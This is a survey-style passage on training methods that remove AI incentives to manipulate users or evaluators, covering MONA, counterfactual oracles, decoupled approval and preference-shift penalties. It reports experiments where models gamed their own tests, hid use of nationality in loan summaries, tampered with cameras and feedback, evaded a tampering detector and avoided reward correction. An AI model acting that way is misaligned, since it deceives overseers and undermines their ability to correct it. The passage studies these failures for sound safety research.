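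Model size affects much besides persuasion, so the researchers would also have to vary persuasion separately. They could limit message length and speed, which lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments, though this might also make the AI less useful. They could test whether better evaluation cancels the effect by varying how much evaluators know about the results of the advice. To measure outcomes, they could record people's choices and apply checks such as those in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which a judge model looks for cliffhangers, guilt-inducing language and other attempts to bring users back.

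The comparison would need roughly 1,400 people per group, about twice as many as the feedback experiment proposed earlier, to detect the same rise in harmful choices if it occurred only in the large model. Training on real return visits would also be slow, since ten rounds would take at least ten weeks if each reward were measured over one week. Using simulated users would be faster, but the result would depend on whether persuasion wears off as quickly in them as it does in people.

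## Myopic training as a remedy

A reward that arrives late can reinforce an early remark only if the training software passes it back. Developers can turn this off. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The sum credits the action with all the reward that follows, including extra reward from an evaluator whom the action has changed. Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 leaves only the immediate reward, $r(s_i,a_i)$. Training then no longer favors giving up reward now to change a person so that they give more later. It also stops favoring useful actions with delayed benefits, such as the clarifying question in *CollabLLM*, which helps only after the user has answered.

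### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful investments. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains an agent one step at a time to maximize

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model of people's judgments or a hand-written rule, but the estimate must not depend on the action's observed results.

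Suppose the news app from the earlier example could also show a background article on an election, which readers click 20 percent of the time. Readers click varied news 30 percent of the time, so purely myopic training would favor varied news. If an editor expects the background article to help readers follow later coverage and adds 0.2 to its reward, its average reward rises to 0.4 and the app learns to show it. The editor adds nothing for outrage, which stays at 0.1. If readers did develop a taste for outrage, training would not reward any earlier recommendation for it.

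The path test for causal diagrams gives the same result. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result of its action, on the immediate reward and on the approval, but not on any later state or reward. So the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### Three tests

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted toward the first.

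In the test of delegated oversight, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then a program that the software scored on those tests. A judge model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model submitted a program that sorted the list. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.)

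The test of encoded reasoning used invented loan applications. The model summarized each application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model averaged more than 0.4 without triggering the penalty. It had learned to write more favorable summaries for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced its score.

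In the sensor-tampering experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. The approval signal came from the expected future reward of an agent that always pushed in just one box. The final rates in the table's last row come from the original researchers' released data, as reported in Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

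| Setting | Ordinary training | MONA | Reward that MONA gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated oversight | Trivial tests, poor programs | Better programs on independent tests | Some of the score from the model's own tests |
| Encoded reasoning | Hidden use of nationality, well above 0.4 | No use of nationality, about 0.4 | Up to 0.6 per application |
| Sensor tampering | Camera trick in 91.5% of episodes | Camera trick in 0%, intended behavior in 99.9% | The reward for the second box |

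In each setting, the extra reward was illegitimate by design, so giving it up was an improvement. The tests therefore don't show how much MONA loses when a long-term strategy is good. None of the tests involves a person whose preferences change, either. The closest parallel is the programming test, where the agent's first step determines the standard its second step must meet.

The grid experiment gave some idea of how much performance myopic training loses when oversight is poor. When the researchers added random noise to the approval signal, agents with a one-step horizon performed the task less reliably. Lengthening the horizon compensated for the noise until the horizon was long enough for agents to benefit from the camera trick. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, put the safe range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. They could find this range because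 they knew how the trick worked. A developer who doesn't know how long a harmful strategy takes has to guess which horizons are safe.

### What the overseer knows

Filan asked why MONA worked in the programming test at all, since a trivial test is still correct and one-step training should reward it as much as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the judge model probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, though its instructions concerned correctness. He considers this realistic because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Myopic training removed the reward for writing bad tests, but the model probably learned to write good ones because the judge scored them higher. Similarly, if an overseer rates flattering and candid replies equally, myopic training gives the model no incentive to become candid.

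A better-informed overseer can make things worse. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on an actual outcome. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which was not trained further, and rewarded the agent according to the copy's decision. The hidden use of nationality came back because the tone of the summaries swayed the copy. The same could happen with a person in the copy's place. If a chatbot earns approval whenever its users return the next day, training rewards whatever brings them back, even with $\gamma$ at 0. The estimates of future reward that YouTube and Meta learn from users' later behavior would have the same flaw if used as approval signals.

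Forecasts can bring back the incentive to manipulate even when nobody observes an outcome. The companion app's remark that a friend never cared makes users more likely to return. An overseer who foresees the return visits, but not that the remark isolates people, will approve of it. An overseer who foresees neither effect has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees both will object. Filan considers the first case the most dangerous. Lindner thinks it is less likely than the other two, but he agrees that a prediction market could produce it and says the team has no general method for designing a safe approval signal.

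Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in the grid with simple learned classifiers. The best run never used the camera trick, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath also ran most configurations only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

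### One misleading step

MONA does not address influence that works within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and clickbait is another. Lindner describes the usual form of RLHF as "kind of MONA already", since it trains models on people's judgments of single responses. Wen and colleagues' models still learned to mislead their evaluators through such training.

The researchers argue for MONA on the grounds that people can detect and correct one-step tricks more easily than long strategies. This held in the programming test, where the model sometimes listed the expected answer to every test case instead of solving the problem. Those programs were long, so a length penalty was enough to discourage them. The argument is less convincing for deceiving the overseer, because a false claim can be short and a hurried rater may be unable to check it.

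How much myopic training limits manipulation depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one message, training can reward flattery but not a plan that spans a week. If a step is a week of conversations, one-step training permits nearly everything that training over a long horizon would. Lindner recommends the longest step within which the system can neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people could not recover from. Choosing that length for a companion app requires knowing how quickly users become attached.

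### Loops outside the training run

Even if training passes no reward back to earlier steps, a company may choose between finished models by their long-run results, which adds an outer loop around the training. Suppose the news app's developer trains ten versions myopically, and one happens to overestimate the appeal of outrage. This version gets fewer clicks than the others in a live test of up to four rounds, but the most in a test of six or more, because readers' tastes have changed by then. If the developer keeps the winner, the length of the live test acts as a second horizon.

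The best evidence that selecting among models can undo the effect of myopic training comes from Krueger and colleagues' toy environments, where it often did. Deployed systems also go through this kind of selection. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all tested new versions on users, in some cases for weeks, but their reports don't show whether any version did well because it had changed people. Choosing among a few versions is also a much weaker search than training, because it can favor only tactics that some version already has.

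Retraining on fresh data doesn't reward the earlier version of a model for changing its users, but the amount of data a behavior generates can act as a hidden reward. If a chatbot uses a clingy style with half of its users, and those users then send twice as many messages as the others, two thirds of the logged replies will be clingy. A new model that imitates the whole log will use the style with about 67 percent of users, and the one after that with 80 percent. Giving each user equal weight in the training data would stop this particular drift.

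The developer could also compare versions only by the reactions of people who have just started using them. Those reactions can't reflect influence that built up over weeks, but they can't reflect slow benefits either, so this test would tend to favor clickbait.

### Plans learned elsewhere

A myopic objective limits which behaviors training reinforces, but it doesn't determine how the model chooses its actions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs although they are trained only to predict the next token. A model can pick up long-term strategies from human text in the same way. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants needed only instructions, not extra training, to steer people over a whole conversation.

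MONA may even encourage a habit of planning, because its overseer rewards steps that serve a long-term plan. In a report on AI systems that might fake good behavior during training, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He applies this argument even to short episodes if the training aims to produce long-term optimization.

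Myopic training can remove some plans an agent already has. Farquhar and colleagues started with a grid agent that always used the camera trick, and training with MONA eliminated the trick. The approval signal favored pushing a box toward the hole over preparing the trick, so the agent got less reward as soon as it began preparing. Training would not remove a manipulative habit that the overseer rates as highly as the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA gives an agent no new incentive for such strategies.

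### When the trade is worth making

An agent trained with MONA can outperform the people who oversee it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. But the agent may miss strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. Filan replies that strong players took the move seriously once they saw it, so experts might have approved of it after some thought. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of an amateur-level program and measuring how far it surpasses its overseer.

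In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for current systems, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. It is less certain that developers could do the same for slow changes in users' tastes, since field experiments have trouble detecting these changes at all. The disadvantages of myopic training also vary a great deal between products.

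Recommenders would lose relatively little from myopic training. Many are nearly myopic already, and a longer horizon brought Meta only a modest gain in conversions. Without long-horizon credit, a recommender would be worse at introducing people to unfamiliar subjects and would need another defense against clickbait. Approval could address both problems, but Heath considers capturing "genuine user value" the core difficulty. For a news or social media feed, removing the incentive to reshape tastes seems worth losing a few percent of conversions. The tradeoff would be worse for a language course, because lasting change is what the user is paying for.

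Myopic training makes a chat assistant somewhat worse at managing conversations, for example at knowing when to ask a question. An overseer who sees why a question is useful could reward it directly, which might restore much of that skill. Developers would lose little by leaving return visits out of the reward, and they would avoid an incentive to foster dependence. They would still need better-informed raters to deal with flattery.

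Myopic training hurts long-running agents the most. Lindner suggests that developers could let an agent work for an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. An eight-hour task would then need eight judgments instead of one, and he expects good approval feedback to be expensive. An unusual approach that succeeds only at the end would get no credit for its success.

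Developers may not need to accept this drawback when fixed tests determine the agent's score, since the agent then gains nothing by influencing people. Myopia is more useful when the agent writes its own tests, reports its progress to the person who will rate it, or works with that person for weeks, because its early steps can then change how someone judges the later ones.

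## Fixed, counterfactual and separate evaluators

Developers can also change whose reactions determine the reward, without changing the system's planning horizon. If the reward never depends on people the system has already influenced, even a system that plans far ahead gets no extra reward for influencing them.

### A user model fixed beforehand

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Suppose the developer of the ten-round news app finds that a new reader clicks varied news 30 percent of the time and outrage 10 percent of the time, and freezes those rates in the model. Ten rounds of varied news then yield 3.0 predicted clicks, and ten rounds of outrage yield 1.0. Outrage would still change the reader's taste and bring 4.5 real clicks, but those clicks no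 longer count toward the reward, however long the horizon.

The model's training data can bring the incentive back. Suppose the developer fits the model to old logs and includes the reader's history as an input. The model learns that readers who have seen three outrage items click the next one 60 percent of the time, so outrage earns 4.5 predicted clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that when a user model is built from past clicks, as is common, its predictions still depend on how people react to recommended content. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests using a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on users who each saw a single post. It also warns that an incentive to control one thing can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. For example, a recommender that still gains from readers' loyalty might choose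 the posts that also change their opinions.

A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the system and clicks every political post that appears. The old model still predicts few such clicks, so the system keeps showing few political posts. The developer could refit the model to recent clicks, but this can restore the incentive to manipulate. If the developer refits it after round three and training counts all ten rounds, outrage again earns 0.3 + 4.2 = 4.5.

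In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that judge their whole plan by the current reward function. If such an agent anticipates that an update will change its later choices, it has a reason to prevent the update. In the grid world where the reward function wrongly favors rocks, it avoids the user who would correct the error and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if the current function will last forever has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. A recommender built this second way would neither seek nor resist a refit, but after each one it would serve any taste it had accidentally created.

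### What the user would have said

A counterfactual evaluator is the user as they would have been if the system had followed some fixed, harmless policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. If an agent must maximize the reward that was described in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note in it, but the note is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

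In the grid world, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can work out that the user would have changed the reward to favor diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

This design can make an agent ignore real corrections. Suppose the harmless policy for a news app is to show varied news, but the app shows a reader so many crime stories that the reader complains. The reader would not have complained under the harmless policy, so the complaint doesn't affect the app's goal. The agent still has an incentive to find out what the user would have wanted, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

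### Learning a goal the agent cannot steer

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In their main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. A company that learns what its users want can do something similar by driving away users who are hard to please.

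A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function that the process will produce. In symbols, let $e(h)$ be the average reward function learned after a complete history $h$. The sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must also hold from every point partway through. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is meant to earn reward when that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward. Each reward function still has a 50 percent chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will choose the reversal and lose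 on purpose because losing is easier.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They took the mother's answer as correct. The counterfactual agent used the answer she would have given if the agent had gone straight to her, while the standard agent used the answer of whichever parent it asked first. An agent that asked nobody gave each career equal weight.

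| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, although her answer is certain | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer random and independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random, but both agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

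In the second row, the standard agent avoids the question because an answer would commit it to the less profitable career. A chatbot would be in a similar position if it gained by not asking whether its advice worked.

Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, in which the agent treats feedback as evidence about preferences that the agent cannot change. If it knows that flattery adds two stars to any rating, it gains nothing from the extra stars. But the designer has to specify how people produce ratings, including ratings the agent has influenced. The agent can't check this specification against the true preferences because it never observes them.

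Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the serious limitation that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable." Developers would have to decide in advance what counts as valid feedback, which is hard to reconcile with products that learn continually from their users.

### An oracle scored on unread answers

An answer can't influence anyone who never reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a question-answering system, or oracle, with no incentive to manipulate its readers. Occasionally, at random, the software hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If $E$ is the event that the answer stays hidden, $F$ the quantity to predict and $o$ the answer, a suitable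 reward is

$$R=-\mathbf{1}_E\,(F-o)^2$$

The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the prediction.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. Training on published forecasts could have led the network to predict 10.5 for this company, which would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

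The oracle's published forecasts are wrong by design, because they describe what would happen without them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want this from a warning, since they hope to prevent what it predicts. It also proposes a version of the oracle whose answers go unread only in the model it uses for planning.

The design works only for questions with answers that software can check. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People also can't ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow. If the software hides 1 percent of answers, 100 questions provide one training example on average. A recommender can't use this method to learn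 from clicks, since people can't click on an item they never saw.

### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the human evaluator but separates the action being rated from the action being taken. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

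In their smallest example, the supervisor's true rating is 1 for useful work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary learner asks about the action it has just carried out, so it receives 1 for work and 10 for tampering. A decoupled learner asks about an action chosen independently of the one it carries out. If it picks each action half the time, tampering raises both ratings by 5 on average, so work scores 6 and tampering scores 5.

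The proof for policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly, follows the same reasoning. Let $k$ be the action in question, $\delta(k)$ its true rating and $c$ the corruption caused by the action the agent carried out. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\nabla\log\pi(k)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last factor is zero for any policy, so the corruption has no average effect. Q-learning needs an extra correction because the policy changes during training. When the policy favors tampering, the agent tampers more often and also asks about tampering more often, so the two become correlated. The agent favored work more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, and in 15 runs without it.

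The researchers also trained agents in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. An agent could corrupt the feedback by pushing a block. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take an apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which did not penalize tampering.

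| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

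The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6 percent probably reflects accidental contact with the blocks. All the approval agents were myopic, and most of the improvement over ordinary training came with myopia. Those without decoupling still tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

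In another task, the supervisor penalized tampering, and no approval agent tampered in more than 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the supervisor doesn't recognize tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80 percent of its supervisor's reward in each of 1,000 small random environments, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35 percent.

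The proof assumes that corruption changes all ratings by the same amount. Flattery that puts a rater in a generous mood might come close to this, but a preference shift does not. Suppose a reader would rate varied news 1 and outrage 0, and seeing outrage adds 4 only to the outrage rating. Outrage then averages 2 if the app shows it half the time, but 0.4 if the app shows it 10 percent of the time. It outscores varied news whenever the app shows it more than 25 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and suggest that their method may still work if the agent seldom takes them. Their experiments did not include a human supervisor, who would also have to judge actions without seeing the results.

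### Removing the route through the user

In their 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues generalize several of these designs. The developer first names the delicate part of the state, $Z$, such as a reader's political beliefs. The agent then chooses an action $a$ to maximize the expected value of

$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate state would have developed under a default action $\bar a$. This *path-specific objective* counts the effects of $a$ on everything except $Z$. A developer can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how the state normally changes, or by assuming that it stays as it is. A frozen user model corresponds to the last option.

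In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one.

But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Its objective doesn't reward it for helping the person out, even when that would take little effort. The method removes the incentive to use people as a means without creating an incentive to protect them.

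Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate and selected recommenders by the clicks each would have received if it had not influenced those interests. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, since even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

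The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influence from many directions. But they add that this fails if the content that most interests a user also radicalizes them. A system could then cause harm just by predicting well.

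### Why recommendation is harder

Kasirzadeh and Evans object to proofs about reward tampering on the grounds that a user's hidden interests affect the next observed state. Their objection applies to several of these designs: counterfactual reward functions, learning fixed preferences from feedback, and agents that anticipate updates.

Suppose the news app's developer uses the scoring rule that an uninfluenced reader would have chosen, one point per click. The app can't change that rule, but it can still earn more points by creating a taste for outrage. To remove the incentive, the developer must replace the changed reader's clicks with those the unchanged reader would have made. The objection therefore defeats designs that protect only the scoring rule. Path-specific objectives avoid it because they let interests affect clicks but calculate the reward from the interests the reader would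 otherwise have had.

The developer then has to estimate those interests, which nobody can observe directly. Farquhar and colleagues cite a result that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one step without further assumptions. A simulator can replay the same reader under two policies, but the results depend on how it models people.

The developer must also decide which variables count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues let their recommender influence user loyalty, reasoning that a news site may earn it through good service. In a companion app, the same variable could represent emotional dependence.

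### Separate judges for language models

Several language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 used a simpler kind of separation, in which a second model scores some or all of the output. Examples are Meta's safety reward and the outside judge in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*.

If developers freeze such a judge, a chatbot can't gain by gradually changing the judge's preferences, as it might with a user's over weeks of conversation. But even a judge separate from the user still reads what the chatbot writes, and the wording can sway it, as the loan summaries did in the MONA test.

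A judge can also have evidence that the user lacks, such as the error log of a failed booking. This helps only if the judge acts on the evidence, which the veto judge in Williams and colleagues' simulation often failed to do. Designers can instead score the result directly, for example by checking whether a ticket exists, so that the chatbot's wording can't affect that part of the reward.

Frozen judges become outdated because the chatbot learns to exploit their weaknesses during training. Developers can update a judge to penalize new exploits, as Baldo and colleagues do, without restoring the incentive to influence users, provided the penalties come from examining the chatbot's output. If developers instead update the judge with ratings from people who have used the chatbot for months, the judge will learn whatever preferences the chatbot has given those people.

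## Estimating and penalizing changes in users' preferences

A developer could keep rewarding the system for users' current reactions instead of replacing the evaluator, but estimate how much the system would change those users' preferences and subtract a penalty for the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this before deploying a new recommender.

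### Predicting tastes from choices

A platform can log the lists of items it shows (*slates*) and what people pick from them, but it can't log their preferences. Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at step $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and each item as a vector $x$, so that engagement with the item is the dot product $x\cdot u_t$. They also assume a *choice model*, a formula for how people with given preferences choose. Under their model, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate times $e^{\beta x\cdot u_t}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

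The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to estimate a person's next preferences from past slates and choices. The choice model converts the estimate into a predicted choice, and training compares this with what the person actually picked.
2. Let the new recommender produce a slate, simulate a choice from it, add both to the person's history, and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the person's preferences.
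3. Compare the forecast with changes that the developer considers safe.
4. Train the recommender on the simulated users, with a penalty for departing from the safe changes.

The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences. To account for this, one additional network estimates a person's initial preferences from their later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

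### Measuring the shift

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for safe changes. One is no change at all from the initial preferences $u_0$. The other is the *natural preference shift*, which they approximate by the preferences a person would develop under a recommender that shows random items. They measure how far a recommender $\pi$ departs from a baseline by

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t^{\pi}-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

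where $x_t$ is the item the person picks under $\pi$. The formula compares how much the person likes their choices with how much they would have liked the same items had their preferences developed safely.

In an invented example, the first number in each vector stands for sport and the second for politics. A reader starts at (0.8, 0.6) and would stay there under a random feed. A feed of political items, each (0, 1), gradually changes the reader:

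| Step | Reader's preferences | Engagement | Engagement under safe preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Total engagement with the politics feed is 3.4, and the distance is 1.0. Total engagement with a sport feed that leaves the reader unchanged is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so a recommender trained only on engagement over four steps picks politics.

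The penalized objective is

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}[x_t\cdot u_t^{\pi}]-\nu_1 D(u^{\pi},u_0)-\nu_2 D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{rnd}})$$

where $u^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for preferences under the random feed. (One line of the paper's pseudocode adds the penalty, but the derivation subtracts it.) With both weights at one third, maximizing this is the same as maximizing the sum of engagement under the actual, initial and random-feed preferences. Carroll and colleagues used this equal weighting. Politics then scores 3.4 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 8.2 and sport scores 3 × 3.2 = 9.6, so the recommender picks sport.

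$D$ can be close to zero even when tastes have changed, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. A reader whose tastes move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) likes an item at (0.7, 0.7) as much as before, so if they now pick only such items, the penalty is zero. If they would have liked the chosen items better before the change, the penalty is negative.

### Results with simulated users

Nobody can check estimated preferences against a real person's true ones, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, initially around 130°. After each slate of recommendations, a user expects future feeds to resemble it and tends to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy better. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users'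 choices more predictable near 80°, and most predictable near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those preferences.

Under a random feed, users drifted mostly toward 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the other side of the circle, around 270°. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On histories outside the training set, it predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. It also predicted the average drift under a purely random feed, although none of its training data came from such a feed. It was somewhat less accurate at estimating how existing users' preferences would have changed under another recommender.

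The next table shows the scores when both training and evaluation used the true rules. The last three columns score the same chosen items by other preferences and then add everything up.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
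| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would on balance have slightly disliked at the start. The penalty raised the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. Since training maximized that sum, the increase mainly shows that the training worked. With the penalty, users' preferences also ended up visibly closer to both baselines, which is better evidence that it protected them.

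With the penalty, engagement fell by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. A platform that considers a 0.85 percent rise in viewing time worth reporting would not consider that slight, though a smaller penalty might reduce engagement less. The penalized long-horizon recommender also got less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, so a company that wanted to limit influence and otherwise cared only about engagement would do better to shorten the horizon.

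In practice, a developer would have to train and evaluate recommenders with the learned user model. A penalized recommender trained this way had a true summed score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved with the true rules, while an unpenalized one scored 3.36. But the learned model's estimate for the unpenalized one was 7.17, more than twice its true score. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalized long-horizon recommenders above the unpenalized ones, so they could help a developer choose between candidates, though they would be less reliable for deciding whether a candidate is safe enough to release.

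### What the method assumes

The choice model matters because different preferences can produce the same choices. Suppose a reader picks politics over sport 73 percent of the time. Under the formula above, the reader might value politics 1 point more and choose erratically ($\beta=1$), or value it 0.25 points more and choose consistently ($\beta=4$). If the reader merely becomes more consistent, a platform that assumes a constant $\beta$ will mistake this for growing interest in politics.

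Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences seem too hard to estimate without some such assumption, and that earlier simulations went further by assuming the entire rule by which preferences change. Their estimates held up when the choice model was moderately wrong. Wrong models also predicted choices less accurately, so a platform could compare several and keep the most accurate. Such a comparison cannot distinguish models that predict choices equally well, and they acknowledge that the correct estimate of someone's preferences may be impossible to identify. This ambiguity caused no problems in their experiment, where preferences were points on a circle.

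The training logs were also unusually helpful. About 40 percent of the slates were what the random recommender would show, and the rest concentrated on randomly chosen kinds of content. A real recommender mostly shows people what it predicts they will like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that learning from logs requires the old system to have had some chance of taking any action the new one would take. For slow influence, the old system must have had some chance of taking the whole sequence of actions. If an old feed showed outrage in a random tenth of rounds, the chance of a run of five outrage items starting at any given round would be about 1 in 100,000, so a forecast of what constant outrage does to people would be mostly extrapolation.

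A random feed is a doubtful baseline for no influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations. A random feed also reflects the catalog, so if 80 percent of a site's videos are about politics, about 80 percent of the "natural" recommendations will be too. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see and digest all the available content. They chose random feeds because these at least remove the recommender's choices.

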